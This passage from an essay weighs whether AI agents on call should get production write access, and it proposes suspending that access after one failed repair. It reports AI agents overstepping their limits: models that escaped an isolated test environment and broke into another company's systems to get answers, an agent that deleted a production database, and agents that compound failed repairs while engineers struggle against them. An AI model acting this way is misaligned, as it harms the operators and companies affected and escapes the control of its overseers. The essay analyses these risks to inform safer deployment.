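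An agent allowed to make changes in production could restore service before an engineer starts work, and people would be woken less often. A read-only policy would rule out much of this benefit. But the approach also depends on the agent recognizing when it can't handle a problem. The SREGym tests give some reason to doubt that it would, since agents often settled on the first plausible anomaly.

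In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects some teams to follow Tane's advice and expects agents to fix many incidents, but worries about the ones an agent cannot fix. The argument starts from Ashby's Law, a principle of control theory that a controller must be more complex to handle a wider range of situations. This complexity makes an agent useful on call, but also makes the agent's behavior harder for people to predict.

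Hochstein describes an agent that tries to repair a difficult fault, makes it worse and keeps trying. Engineers who join later must understand the original fault, the agent's changes and how the two interact, and they may even have to fight the agent while it is still acting. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) quotes Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an operations engineer who has written a paper on this risk, warning that an agent can build further actions on its first mistake.

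Hochstein's main example of unfamiliar behavior is a security test in which OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated test environment, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers. A human colleague who did this to finish a task would seem unreasonable, and Hochstein expects more capable models to become harder to predict. But the models were working on a cybersecurity challenge, so the example is weak evidence of how often an agent restoring a web service would behave this way.

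The PocketOS deletion partly fits the prediction, because the agent turned a problem in staging into a production outage. But the outage was easy to explain, because a single request had deleted the database and Crane soon knew which request it was. None of the nine cases clearly shows engineers struggling to understand a long series of failed repairs by an agent.

The disagreement depends largely on how often an agent would make an outage much longer. Suppose agents on call restore service 10 minutes sooner in nine incidents out of ten, but make the outage 10 hours longer in a fraction q of incidents. On average, they save 9 minutes per incident and add 600q minutes, so they reduce total downtime only if q is below 1.5%. Nobody has published a measurement of q for agents in production. A company that cannot survive a 10-hour outage would need q to be much lower than 1.5%.

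A company can reduce this risk and still allow automatic repairs by suspending the agent's write access after one failed repair. The agent would then page an engineer and continue to run read-only probes. The engineer would have only one of the agent's changes to understand and, if necessary, reverse.
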